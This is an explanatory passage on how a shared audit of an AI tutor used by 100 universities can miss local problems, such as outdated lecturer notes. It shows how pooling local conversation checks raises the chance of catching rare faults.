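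A shared auditor also cannot see all the conditions at each university. A lecturer might switch off the setting that makes the tutor give hints first, or a university might have a much larger share of students who write in a second language than the audit sample did.

Course material is probably the most common difference. Suppose the tutor passes the shared audit, and then a lecturer uploads economics notes from 2019 that give an old interest rate as the current one. The tutor repeats the rate and correctly cites the notes. The local check has a 95% chance of finding the mistake only if it appears in at least one in 20 conversations. The lecturer could find it much faster by asking the tutor about the facts in her notes that are most likely to have changed.

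The shared auditor could also miss a serious fault in the tutor itself, leaving all 100 universities relying on the same mistaken report. The universities can reduce this risk by sending her the results of their local checks. Together they read 5,900 conversations, which gives them a 99.7% chance of seeing a fault that affects one conversation in a thousand, provided the local judges recognise it.
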